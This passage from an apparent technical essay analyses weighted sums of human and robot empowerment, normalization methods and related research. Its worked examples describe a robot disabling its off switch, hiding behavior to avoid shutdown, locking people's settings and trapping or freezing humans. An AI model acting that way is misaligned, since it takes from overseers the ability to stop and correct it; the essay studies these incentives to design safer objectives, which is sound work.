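Once the signal is well above the noise, doubling the power adds only about half a bit. Multiplying the power by a hundred, which means ten times the force, adds 3.28 bits here. At w = 0.01, that gain justifies a human loss of 0.03 bits. A hundred channels that each have their own power supply add 198 bits and justify a loss of nearly 2. If the channels must share the original power, the total never exceeds 10.82 bits, however many channels there are. A fixed power budget limits the effect of extra channels only if it covers the whole system, and a company that runs one AI system on a thousand robots would usually supply each robot with its own power.

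The horizon and the sensor also affect the number of channels. Shah and colleagues simulated two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips, each controlled by a separate agent. The planning horizon was 1.3 seconds in steps of 0.01 seconds, so each action sequence contained 130 torques. But each agent sensed only the final angle of its own pendulum, so it had one channel. Sensing the angle at every step could have given it up to 130.

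Even with a single channel, a longer horizon can add bits by making the channel stronger. The effect of a small push on an upright pendulum grows as the pendulum falls, so the push changes the pendulum's angle more after a second than after a hundredth of a second. In systems where the effect of a push grows exponentially, the number of bits can rise roughly in proportion to the horizon, until the sensor reaches the limit of its range.

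The robot's own term grows slowly with its strength, but that strength can reduce the human term. In the pendulum experiment, where each agent maximized its own empowerment, a much stronger agent tended to hold its pendulum upright and restrict the weaker agent through the tendon. When the agents had similar strength, both could reach the upright position. A stronger robot can also add more noise to a person's channel. Suppose the person's signal has a power of 15 and the noise has a power of 1, which gives 2 bits. If the robot adds interference with a power of 4, the person has only 1 bit left.

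### How sensors and noise can reverse the mismatch

A large action set gives a robot high empowerment only if the robot can reliably perceive the results of its actions. If the robot with 1,000 switches can't see them and senses only a lamp that lights when an even number are on, its empowerment is 1 bit. If it has a counter that shows how many are on, its empowerment is at most 9.97 bits.

Noise has a similar effect. If each switch independently ends up in the wrong position one time in ten, the robot's 1,000 bits fall to 531. If the error rate is 45 percent, they fall to 7.2 bits. A person who can reliably set and see ten switches has 10 bits, so the robot has less empowerment than the person despite having a hundred times as many switches. At w = 0.01, the robot's entire control over its switches justifies a human loss of only 0.07 bits.

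A designer who adds cameras, better logs or error checking to a robot may also increase its range sharply without giving it any new action. This happens only where the robot's actions have an effect. In the grid world of Salge and colleagues, an agent that can't push the box has the same empowerment in every cell whether or not it can see the box.

Noise is more likely to limit a robot that moves physical objects than a software agent. A program that writes a file can usually read it back exactly and try again if the write failed. A person who depends on the same computer system may receive only a short message about what happened. The program's better sensors would then add to the advantage it has from more actions.

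### How many bits a person can use

Human behavior, by comparison, has a throughput of only about 10 bits per second, as Zheng and Meister (2024) concluded in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* after reviewing measurements from most of a century. This counts just the information in the choices that matter to a task.

Their main example is a skilled typist who copies 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's throughput is about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to type random characters. A ceiling of T log₂ n, the number of keystrokes times the logarithm of the number of keys, would be 49 bits per second with 30 keys and would therefore overstate what the typist can do.

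The other activities in their review fall in a similar range:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 4.9 |
| Playing StarCraft, a fast strategy game, as a professional | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognizing objects | 30 to 50 |

A separate experiment gives a lower figure for one part of this process. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long participants saw it. They estimated from the accuracy of the responses that people can select and prioritize information at 3 to 4 bits per second.

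These rates give a rough scale for w. Suppose that the designer computes both terms over the same number of seconds, using whole paths, and that the person can contribute h bits per second and the robot r. The ceiling on the weighted robot term is then higher than the ceiling on the human term whenever

w > h / r

Giving both the same horizon doesn't solve the problem, because the horizon cancels. Zheng and Meister imagine future roads built for "machines with cognition at kilobits/s". For a machine at 1,000 bits per second and a person at 10, the two ceilings are equal at w = 0.01. For a software agent that could choose and check every bit it sent over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, they would be equal at w = 0.0000001. Few agents control their data so completely, and a data rate is not a range, but the example shows how far apart the two terms could be.

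Organizers of StarCraft tournaments have dealt with a similar mismatch by limiting how fast programs can act. Zheng and Meister note that programs may play against people through the same interface only at a rate of actions that humans can sustain. Such a limit lowers the robot's maximum empowerment, so the designer does not have to compensate with a smaller weight.

### Objections to the figure of 10 bits per second

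Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover when they trip. He said including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a way for information to enter the brain. For example, they describe an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and calculate that learning this narrower range of angles amounts to only about two bits. This estimate is a reasonable answer to the claim that people absorb vast amounts of detail without noticing, but it doesn't measure the control of muscles, which was Sauerbrei's point.

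The objection matters more for empowerment than for their original question. They treat the force of a keystroke as noise because it doesn't change the text. Empowerment isn't measured against a task, so the force counts if the person can vary it and feel the difference. A person's empowerment could therefore be well above 10 bits per second, depending on how finely the designer models the body and the senses. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, describes the same division. Someone who turns one face of a Rubik's cube makes a single choice, while the fingers, muscles and sense of touch carry out a complicated movement that the 10 bits don't include.

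The 10 bits are therefore best read as an estimate of deliberate choice, which is probably closer to what a designer wants to protect than every variation in a person's movements. Even if human empowerment were 100 times higher, the weight at which the two ceilings are equal for the 100-megabit agent would rise only from 0.0000001 to 0.00001.

Better interfaces may not close the gap either. Zheng and Meister predict that a person with an electrode implant would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, and calculate that one leading implant decodes intended handwriting at 1.5 bits per second. Jiang considers it an open question whether the brain contains a faster stream of plans that an interface could read, because all existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies. But Jiang expects that the speed at which people form new goals will increasingly limit the gains from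 more electrodes.

A designer could instead compute the human term over a longer time than the robot term. At 10 bits per second, a person needs 100 seconds to match the 1,000 switches that the robot can set in one step. With a weight of w = 0.01, one second of the 100-megabit agent would still contribute up to a million bits, so the human horizon would have to be about 28 hours to match it.

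## When the robot's gain costs the human control

A large range for the robot's term makes a large human loss possible, not inevitable. A robot that repairs a bridge may raise both terms, because it and the people nearby can then reach the other side. The weight matters only when the policy with more robot empowerment leaves the human with less. The size of the loss then depends on how many bits the robot gains for each bit the human loses, and on whether this rate changes as the robot gains more empowerment.

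### The conversion rate

Let H be the human's empowerment under the policy that is best for the human, and let x be the number of bits the human loses under some other policy. If R(x) is the highest robot empowerment available at that loss, the weighted sum is

H − x + w R(x)

The conversion rate is the increase in R divided by the increase in x. Taking a little more from the human raises the sum as long as the rate is above 1/w.

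If the rate has the same value c throughout, then R(x) = R(0) + cx, and the sum becomes

H + w R(0) + (wc − 1) x

The weighted sum is a straight line in x, so its highest point is at one end. The robot therefore takes nothing from the human when wc is below 1 and everything it can when wc is above 1.

Suppose a person has 20 bits and the robot gains 50 bits for each one the person loses. At w = 0.019, each traded bit lowers the sum by 0.05, so the person keeps all 20. At w = 0.021, each traded bit raises the sum by 0.05, so the robot takes all 20, although the sum rises by only 1 in total. A designer who tested the robot at w = 0.019 would not see this problem. But if an upgrade later raised the conversion rate from 50 to 55, the robot would take everything at that weight too.

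A one-for-one division is much safer. Suppose the human and the robot divide 20 identical switches, and each switch gives one bit to whoever controls it and can see it. The conversion rate is 1, so any weight below 1, whether 0.01 or 0.99, leaves all 20 switches with the human.

The rate can also fall as the robot takes more. Suppose a movable wall divides a floor of 1,000 cells, and the human and the robot can each reach and sense every cell on their own side. If the human has h cells and the robot r, the sum is log₂ h + w log₂ r. Moving the wall slightly in the robot's favor gains the robot about h/r bits for each bit the human loses. The sum is largest where h/r = 1/w, so the robot's share of the floor is w/(1 + w), which grows gradually with the weight. At w = 0.01 the robot takes about 10 cells, and the human loses 0.014 bits compared with having the whole floor. At w = 0.1 it takes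 about 91 cells, and the human loses 0.14 bits.

When the rate rises with each step, the robot again takes all or nothing. Suppose a robot can enter a computer system worth 500 bits to it, but only after locking ten settings that the human could otherwise change, each worth one bit. The first nine locks take nine bits from the human and gain the robot nothing. Over all ten locks, the robot gains an average of 50 bits for each bit the human loses, so a robot that compares complete plans locks every setting if w is above 0.02. A robot that considers one lock at a time, and doesn't look far enough ahead to reach the system, never starts. The game companion and the agents of Shah and colleagues also choose one action at a time, so their good behavior would be weak evidence about a system that plans long sequences with the same weights.

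### Control over a shared variable

Salge and Polani call control over a shared variable "a limited resource", because if one agent controls it fully, the other has no control over it. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, give this idea a mathematical form. They treat two agents in one environment as a multiple-access channel, in which two senders transmit to the same receiver. If A and B are the agents' actions and X is the next state of the environment, their rates of transmission satisfy

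rate of A + rate of B ≤ I(A, B; X)

Once the agents reach this limit, another bit for one means one bit less for the other, so the conversion rate is 1.

This result covers a single step and assumes that both agents perceive the whole environment. Even then, conflict is not inevitable, because in some channels both agents can transmit at their maximum rates at once, as when each operates a separate lamp. Capdepuy and colleagues also searched numerically through channels with two actions per agent and four environment states, and found that coordination could as much as double the total capacity. But this gain disappears if one doesn't count the information that the agents already shared in order to coordinate.

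The limit applies to control that both agents exercise at the same time. Empowerment measures what each agent could do given how the other behaves, so the two terms can add up to more than the limit. Suppose the human and the robot each have a switch that turns the same hallway lamp on or off. If neither normally touches their switch, each has one bit of empowerment, for a total of two bits, although the lamp has only two states and the limit is therefore one bit.

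If the human flips the switch unpredictably half the time, the robot has no empowerment over the lamp. If the human's switch were disconnected, the robot would gain one bit and the human would lose one. If the human flips it only one time in ten, the robot already has 0.53 bits and would gain 0.47. In both cases, disconnecting the switch lowers the weighted sum for any weight below 1 on the robot's empowerment.

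### Disabling an off switch

A small weight fails when one human bit controls access to many robot bits. Suppose a person can turn a robot off and can see whether it is running, which gives the person one bit. While it is running, the robot can set and sense 1,000 switches of its own. If the person is about to turn it off, disabling the off switch saves the robot 1,000 bits. At w = 0.01, this gain is worth 10 human bits, while the person loses one. The robot would leave the off switch alone only if the weight were below 0.001.

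The gain is smaller if the person might not use the off switch. Let q be the probability that the person turns the robot off before it can act. The robot's channel works with probability 1 − q and otherwise carries nothing, so its empowerment is 1,000(1 − q) bits. Disabling the off switch raises its empowerment to 1,000 bits, a gain of 1,000q bits.

| Chance that the person turns the robot off | Robot's gain from disabling the switch (bits) | Human loss it justifies at w = 0.01 (bits) | Weight must be below |
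|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 0.002 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.001 |

The human loses one bit in every row because empowerment counts the option of using the switch, no matter how rarely the human uses it. The robot's incentive to disable the switch is therefore strongest when the human is most likely to want the robot off.

The robot can also raise its own term by making shutdown less likely, either by behaving well or by hiding behavior that would lead the person to shut it down. If both methods lower q by the same amount, they add the same number of bits to the robot's term.

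Another possible solution is the trust function from the companion game, which made the companion ignore moves by which the player would probably kill it. Salge and Polani suggest a similar assumption for real robots. Here, that assumption would set q to zero in the robot's model, so the robot would expect no gain from disabling the switch. But the model would then be wrong about what the person might do, and a robot that learned from experience might correct that error.

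A longer horizon can make the trade much worse. Suppose that both terms count whole paths over 100 steps, that shutdown is permanent, and that the person can use the off switch at any step or never. The person then has 101 options, or 6.66 bits, while a robot that resets its 1,000 switches at every step has 100,000 bits. If the person would otherwise turn the robot off immediately, the conversion rate is about 15,000, and the weight would have to be below 0.00007. If the person could also turn the robot back on, the off switch would be worth up to one bit per step, and the rate would return to about 1,000.

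At w = 0 the robot gains nothing for itself by disabling the switch, but it may still avoid being paused or destroyed if it expects that to reduce people's power.

### Robot empowerment near a person who can stop it

Salge and Polani simulated a simple off switch of this kind. A robot moves through a room with obstacles and shuts down whenever it is within a fixed safety distance of a person. They calculated the robot's empowerment at each position. It is zero inside the shutdown distance, because the robot can no longer act, and it is reduced just outside, where the person's next movements could stop the robot.

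They then changed only the robot's model of how the person would move over the next three steps, which it predicted using 2,000 random sequences of human actions. With a more accurate model, in which the person was heading in a particular direction, the area of zero empowerment shifted that way and its edge sharpened. The robot could then keep more empowerment close to the person by staying on the opposite side. Better prediction therefore gave the robot more control without taking any from the person, much as a predictable human does in the hallway lamp example.

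Human-to-robot transfer empowerment is highest in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, because there the person can stop the robot by stepping toward it or keep it running by stepping away. The robot's own empowerment begins to fall at this same distance. A robot that maximizes its own empowerment would therefore leave the ring, while one that maximizes transfer empowerment would stay in it.

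Whatever positive weight w the designer chooses, the weighted sum E_H + w E_R might not protect the human's ability to stop this robot. In the simulation, the human's sensor records only the human's own position, so control over the robot adds nothing to E_H. The robot can therefore move out of reach without lowering E_H. To give that control any value, the designer would have to let the human's sensor record whether the robot is running, or add a transfer term.

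Adding a transfer term means choosing another weight. Salge and Polani expect a bit of human empowerment to be worth more than a bit of transfer empowerment, but they give no rate. They mapped each quantity in this room separately, so the simulation shows where the quantities conflict but not how a robot with particular weights would behave.

### Two linked pendulums

In Shah and colleagues' pendulum experiment from April 2026, two agents of unequal strength compete for control. Each agent can apply torque only at its own hinge, but the tendon lets it disturb the other's angle over the 1.3-second horizon.

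To calculate the two empowerments together, Shah and colleagues model the pair as an interference channel. In such a channel, each sender has its own receiver but also disturbs the other's. The calculation has four steps:

1. Predict how both pendulums would move without any torque, and how a small change in each torque would alter each angle.
2. Treat an agent's effect on its own angle as its signal, and its effect on the other pendulum's angle as noise for the other agent.
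3. Find the best way for each agent to distribute its limited power over its sequence of torques, given the noise from the other. This uses the water-filling rule for Gaussian channels.
4. Repeat the third step for each agent in turn until neither can increase its capacity by changing its own distribution. Game theorists call this situation a Nash equilibrium.

An agent then chooses the torque that leads to the highest empowerment in the next state, assuming the other agent applies none. An egoistic agent maximizes its own empowerment, and an altruistic agent maximizes its partner's.

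The researchers varied each agent's maximum torque and recorded which pendulums became upright, defined as within one radian (about 57 degrees) of vertical. When both agents were egoistic, neither became upright with a maximum torque below about 0.5. When agents of similar strength rose together, both had high empowerment, though generally less than when a much stronger agent held the other back.

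In a second set of runs, the right agent was altruistic and the left one remained egoistic. The left pendulum now reached the upright position over a much larger range of torque limits, including some at which it could not have done so with an egoistic partner. Increasing the right agent's torque, which had let it dominate the left agent when both were egoistic, now allowed even weaker left agents to succeed.

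Each of these agents maximized a single empowerment, either its own or its partner's, rather than a weighted sum. If the right agent stands for the robot and the left one for the human, the experiment covers only w = 0 and the limit of a very large w. It can't show at what weight help would turn into dominance, or whether the change would be sudden or gradual. Running the same simulation with a series of intermediate weights would show both.

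### When conflicts appear

A longer horizon can also create a conflict that is absent at a shorter one. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied a simulated human and AI with unrelated goals in a maze of 31 cells. They measured power as how well an agent can expect to do on average over many randomly chosen goals, which is different from empowerment. They set how far ahead the agents looked with a discount factor, which reduces the value of each later step. With a factor of 0.1, an agent gives little weight to anything beyond the next step, while 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 steps.

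The table shows the correlation between the human's power and the AI's power across all positions in the maze. A negative correlation means that positions that give one more power tend to give the other less.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When the agents could block each other, short-sighted agents both did better by staying apart, which reduced the conflict. But the far-sighted AI had the most power in positions from which it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Harris and simonsdsuo write that this effect appeared fairly abruptly above a discount factor of 0.9, or a horizon of about ten steps, though they do not publish data for the values in between. If weighted sums of empowerment behave similarly, a weight that worked in tests with a short horizon could fail at a longer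 one because the robot had found a new way to gain at the human's expense.

The human in this model learned to act before the AI was added and never adapted to it, so the trap probably works better than it would against a person who could learn to avoid the corridor.

A larger action set does not always increase conflict. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* studies an assistant that helps a user in a small grid world with a bystander present. The paper defines a local tradeoff action as one that raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's, compared with a reference assistant. It proves that the bystander loses empowerment overall if the assistant takes such actions often enough that the bystander's total loss from them exceeds its gain from the assistant's other actions. For example, if the extra tradeoff actions lower the bystander's empowerment by at least 3 bits in total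 and the assistant's other actions raise it by at most 2, the bystander loses at least 1 bit overall.

The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four assistants and compared the results with those of an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximizes the user's empowerment | Assistant infers and pursues the user's goal |
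|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

With the empowerment objective, the two most capable assistants harmed the bystander least often. The researchers suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. With the other objective, the most capable assistant harmed the bystander in nearly every layout. The researchers think this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal and used freezing to stop them.

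These assistants' objectives didn't include their own empowerment, so the percentages don't predict how often a robot would take control from people for itself. But they suggest that a new ability can lower the conversion rate if it gives the robot harmless ways to gain empowerment, or raise the rate if it gives the robot new ways to restrict people.

The same paper includes a small test of a weighted sum that gives equal weight to the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had harmed the bystander, the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals as a result. Equal weights had a clear meaning in this test because the user and the bystander moved around the same grid and the researchers measured empowerment over three steps for both,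 but a person and a robot with a thousand switches have no such common scale.

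## Normalizing the two terms

In a weighted sum of raw bits, the human's possible loss grows with the range of the robot's empowerment. A designer can remove this dependence by dividing each term by a normalizer, which measures how large the term can be. If the robot's term then always lies between 0 and 1, a robot with a million bits can add no more to the sum than a robot with ten. But this protection depends on the normalizers, and a capable robot's empowerment may come to exceed its normalizer, or the robot may change the normalizers.

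### A bound that holds for a robot of any size

Let K_H be the human normalizer and K_R the robot normalizer, both in bits. The robot now maximizes

E_H / K_H + w E_R / K_R

Multiplying the whole sum by K_H leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and gives E_H + (w K_H / K_R) E_R, so one robot bit offsets w K_H / K_R human bits. This exchange rate is 0.002 when the human normalizer is 10 bits, the robot normalizer is 1,000 bits and w = 0.2. Normalizing therefore sets the exchange rate, and gives a lower rate for a robot with a larger normalizer even if w stays the same.

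The bound for raw bits holds for any weighted sum of two quantities, so it applies here with w K_H / K_R as the weight. Write e_R for E_R / K_R, and suppose that it lies between 0 and 1 for every available policy. With π* again the policy that has the highest sum and π_H the one that is best for the human,

E_H(π_H) − E_H(π*) ≤ w K_H [e_R(π*) − e_R(π_H)] ≤ w K_H

The last step holds because two numbers between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so the human's loss is at most w times the human normalizer. The proof also assumes that K_H is the same for every policy.

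The cap may still allow too large a loss. If the human's empowerment ranges from 0 to 10 bits and w = 0.2, the human can lose up to two bits, which would reduce 1,024 options to 256.

| Human normalizer (bits) | Loss allowed at w = 0.2 (bits) | Options kept | Loss allowed at w = 0.01 (bits) | Options kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 50% | 0.05 | 97% |
| 10 | 2 | 25% | 0.1 | 93% |
| 100 | 20 | about one in a million | 1 | 50% |
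| 1,000 | 200 | almost none | 10 | 0.1% |

To keep the loss below one bit, the designer needs a weight below 1/K_H. Measuring the human over a longer horizon makes the same weight more protective in the raw sum, but in the normalized sum it raises K_H and therefore the allowed loss. For a person who makes choices at 10 bits per second, an hour of whole-path empowerment is 36,000 bits. At w = 0.01, the robot may take up to 360 of those bits, as much as the person would lose in 36 seconds without any control.

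Normalization greatly improves the result in the off-switch example, where the robot had 1,000 switches and a raw weight of 0.001 or more could lead it to disable the off switch. Suppose the person has 10 bits in total, including one from the off switch. Disabling it lowers the human term by 0.1 and, if the person was about to use it, raises the robot term from 0 to 1. Any weight below 0.1 now protects the off switch, regardless of how many bits the robot has. But if the person has 100 bits in total, the off switch is only a hundredth of the human term, and the weight must be below 0.01. In general, the normalized sum gives any one bit less protection when people have more control over other things.

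### Choosing what to divide by

The next table compares four common normalizers on one example. A robot that could take 243 five-step paths in a corridor and 3,125 on an open floor gains 3.68 bits by choosing the floor.

| Normalizer | Normalized robot term | Between 0 and 1? | Gain from choosing the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | E_R / (T log₂ n) | Yes, while T and n stay the same | 0.32 |
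| Range over available policies | (E_R − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | Yes | 1, if these are the only two policies |
| Bits per step | E_R / T | No, up to log₂ n | 0.74 |
| Running mean and variance | (E_R − μ) / σ | No | 2, if the robot has spent half its time in each place |

A fixed ceiling is easy to calculate, and for the robot it is safe even when it is too high. If noise or poor sensors keep the robot far below its ceiling, its term counts for less. Overestimating is dangerous for the human, because the allowed loss, w K_H, grows with the estimate. The skilled typist had a ceiling of 49 bits per second but a throughput of about 10. With the ceiling as the normalizer, w = 0.2 would allow a loss of 9.8 bits per second, nearly all of that throughput. A careful designer would therefore use a high estimate for the robot and a low one for the human.

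Measuring empowerment in bits per step corrects only for the horizon. A robot that resets 1,000 switches at every step still has 1,000 bits per step, so the human's possible loss still depends on how many switches the robot controls. If both terms have the same horizon T, dividing both by T doesn't change their relative scale.

### Range normalization and irrelevant alternatives

Economists face a similar problem when they add up several people's preferences, because a person's utility has no natural unit. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) scale each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then add the results. They show that this is the only method that satisfies a weakened version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's axioms for group decisions.

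Scaling by the range gives the weight a clear meaning. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, a later paper, characterizes the method by how a planner would trade one person's chance of their best alternative against another person's. In the sum of human and robot empowerment, this rate is w. If the robot ranks risky actions by their average result, as the game companion does, then at w = 0.2 it would accept up to a 20 percent risk of dropping the human's empowerment from its highest value to its lowest in order to raise its own from lowest to highest. At that risk, the human would lose two bits out of ten on average but could lose all ten.

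The drawback of the method is that the choice between two policies can depend on a third that the robot never uses. Suppose that policy A leaves the human with 10 bits and the robot with 0, while policy B leaves the human with 8.5 bits and the robot with 1,000. If these are the only policies, then at w = 0.2, A scores 1 and B scores 0.2. Now suppose the robot gains a third policy that leaves both with 0 bits. The human's range across policies grows from 1.5 bits to 10, so B's score rises to 0.85 + 0.2 = 1.05, while A's stays at 1. The robot now chooses B instead of A, which leaves the human with 1.5 fewer bits.

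Dhillon and Mertens accept such effects. They drop the part of Arrow's independence axiom that requires group decisions to ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. Judging that strength requires comparisons with other options. Their answer is reasonable when the list of social alternatives is fixed, but less reassuring when one of the parties can add to it.

With only two policies, range normalization has the opposite problem. The policy that is better for the human scores at least 1 and the other at most w, so any weight below 1 gives the human strict priority. The robot would give up 1,000 bits of its own empowerment to save the human a hundredth of a bit, which is the kind of rule Salge and Polani rejected.

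MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, study the same problem for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. They prove that normalizers recalculated for each decision can lead to circular choices. Their proof uses three theories with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which here could stand for human, transfer and robot empowerment:

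| Policy | Human term | Transfer term | Robot term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When the robot compares just two policies, each term is 1 for the policy that is better on that term and 0 for the other. Pairwise comparisons of three policies can then form a cycle, in which B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. To avoid cycles, MacAskill and his co-authors calculate each normalizer across all the decisions the agent might face, using probabilities that stay the same as the agent learns.

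### Normalizing by variance

MacAskill and colleagues also argue that the range is the wrong measure of size because it depends only on the two most extreme options. They prefer to give each theory the same variance, which takes every option into account.

The choice between range and variance normalization can change whether the robot takes empowerment from the human. Suppose that 99 of 100 policies leave the human with between 9.5 and 10 bits, and one leaves the human with zero. Half of the policies leave the robot running with full empowerment, and half leave it off. With range normalization and w = 0.1, staying on adds 0.1 to the sum, while taking half a bit from the human subtracts only 0.05. So the robot would take half a bit from the human to stay on. With variance normalization, taking half a bit subtracts about 0.5, because half a bit is about 0.5 standard deviations of the human's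 term. Staying on is two standard deviations of the robot's term, which adds only 0.2 after weighting, so the robot would not take the half bit.

But variance normalization doesn't cap scores at 1. If one policy in 10,000 gives the robot 1,000 bits of empowerment and the rest give it none, the standard deviation is about 10 bits, and the rare policy scores about 100 standard deviations above average. At w = 0.1, it can outweigh ten standard deviations of human empowerment. The result also depends on how the designer counts policies, because listing many near-copies of doing nothing lowers the standard deviation and raises the score for the same gain.

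A robot that doesn't know its range in advance can estimate the mean and variance as it goes. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, do this with running averages. Applied to the robot's term at step t, their formulas are

μ_t = (1 − β) μ_{t−1} + β E_t

ν_t = (1 − β) ν_{t−1} + β E_t²

σ_t² = ν_t − μ_t²

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old values lose influence. They prove that the normalized value (E_t − μ_t) / σ_t always lies within √((1 − β)/β) of zero. For β = 0.0001 this limit is about 100, the same figure as in the example of the rare policy.

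Their method, Pop-Art, helps a neural network learn to predict scores that vary widely in size. Whenever it changes μ or σ, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions in original units stay the same. This makes learning easier without changing which score is better. Adding two separately normalized terms does change the objective, so Pop-Art's success is not evidence that the resulting trade-off is good.

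### Evidence from training with several rewards

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, has the same scale problem. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested a choice among three actions with two objectives in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*. When the two rewards were similar in size, a system trained on their weighted sum made choices that reflected the weights. After they multiplied the first reward by 20, the system chose the best action for the first objective even when that objective had a weight of 0.1 and the second had a weight of 0.9.

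Their alternative sets a limit on how much each objective may change the system's behavior in one update. For objective k, with Q_k(a) as the expected reward of action a, the preferred new behavior is

q_k(a) ∝ π_old(a) exp(Q_k(a) / η_k)

The algorithm chooses η_k so that q_k differs from the old behavior by a set amount. If all rewards for an objective become 20 times as large, η_k does too, and the change cancels. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested this in a simulated running task by making the penalty for energy use ten times as large. Systems trained on a weighted sum no longer ran well, while those trained with the new method still did. But they note that their limits on the difference between q_k and the old behavior do not correspond directly to particular weights. The limits also apply only to single updates, so they don't cap how much human empowerment the final policy gives up.

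More recent work concerns language models, which are commonly trained with a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training favors each answer. Developers with several rewards have usually added them up before this step. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that adding them first favors the rewards that vary most, and that the model may then exploit those rewards at the expense of the others. It proposes reweighting each reward according to its variance.

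In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) normalize each reward separately within each group of answers and then apply the weights. In a test of a small model's use of software tools, this raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3 to 80.7 percent. *BalCapRL* (2026) points out that two answers with the same weighted sum may now receive different advantages. For two rewards, the exchange rate is the written weight multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations, so it can change between groups. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that the method is still a hidden form of weighting, in which conflicting rewards interfere with each other during training.

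Even after normalization, a system's behavior can fail to reflect the weights its designer chose. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (pieces of text). They kept the weight on correct answers at 1 and lowered the weight on length. Lowering it to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of answers to a set of competition problems that were too long, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. The researchers attribute this to short answers being much easier to learn than correct ones. If a robot learns to gain control for itself more easily than to give control to people, a normalized weight could mislead its designer in the same way. The cap on the human's loss applies to the policy that maximizes the sum, and training may produce a different policy.

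They solved this by counting the reward for length only when the answer was correct. Accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, but the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Changing the weight also had more predictable effects.

A designer could likewise count robot empowerment only when human empowerment is at least some threshold. If the best policy for the human reaches the threshold, any policy below it has a lower human term and a robot term of zero, so it can't have the highest sum. With 10 available bits and a threshold of 9.5, the human therefore loses at most half a bit, whatever the weight and however large the robot's empowerment. The designer has to know what threshold is achievable, because a robot that can't reach it ignores its own empowerment.

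*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies noise when rewards hardly vary. If the variance falls to a hundredth of its value, the lower bound on the error in the training signal rises a hundredfold. Programmers often add a small constant to the divisor, as in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), or limit its range, as in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), which keeps it between 0.0001 and one million.

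*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) sets a reward's advantage to zero when that reward doesn't vary within a group. This is sensible when every answer is equally good. But if every plan in a group locks the person out completely, the human term also has no variance, and training then follows only the robot's term.

### When a robot outgrows a fixed normalizer

A fixed normalizer keeps the robot's term below 1 only while the robot's empowerment stays below the normalizer. If the designer sets K_R at 1,000 bits and a later update gives the robot 100,000 bits of storage that it can read and write, its normalized term can reach 100. At w = 0.01, the robot's term can then add 1 to the sum, which is enough to offset the loss of all 10 bits of the human's empowerment.

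Clipping restores the cap. The designer replaces the robot's term with

e_R = the smaller of E_R / K_R and 1

so that control beyond 1,000 bits adds nothing. The robot may still resist being switched off, because that would take its term from 1 to 0, but storage beyond the first 1,000 bits no longer strengthens this motive.

Van Hasselt and colleagues describe how clipping changed the behavior of programs that play Atari games. An earlier system clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so in *Ms. Pac-Man* it treated eating a ghost as no better than eating a pellet, although ghosts are worth far more points. With Pop-Art in place of clipping, the program learned to hunt ghosts. But clipping worked better in *Time Pilot*, where the program with clipped rewards shot at everything that moved and scored more in the long run than the Pop-Art program, which went for a large bonus.

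Clipping the robot's own term is meant to make the robot indifferent to further gains in its own empowerment. Clipping the human term would be a mistake, because the robot could then disempower people without lowering its score. If K_H is 10 bits, for example, the robot could reduce a person's empowerment from 14 bits to 10 and the clipped human term would stay the same.

### When a robot changes a live normalizer

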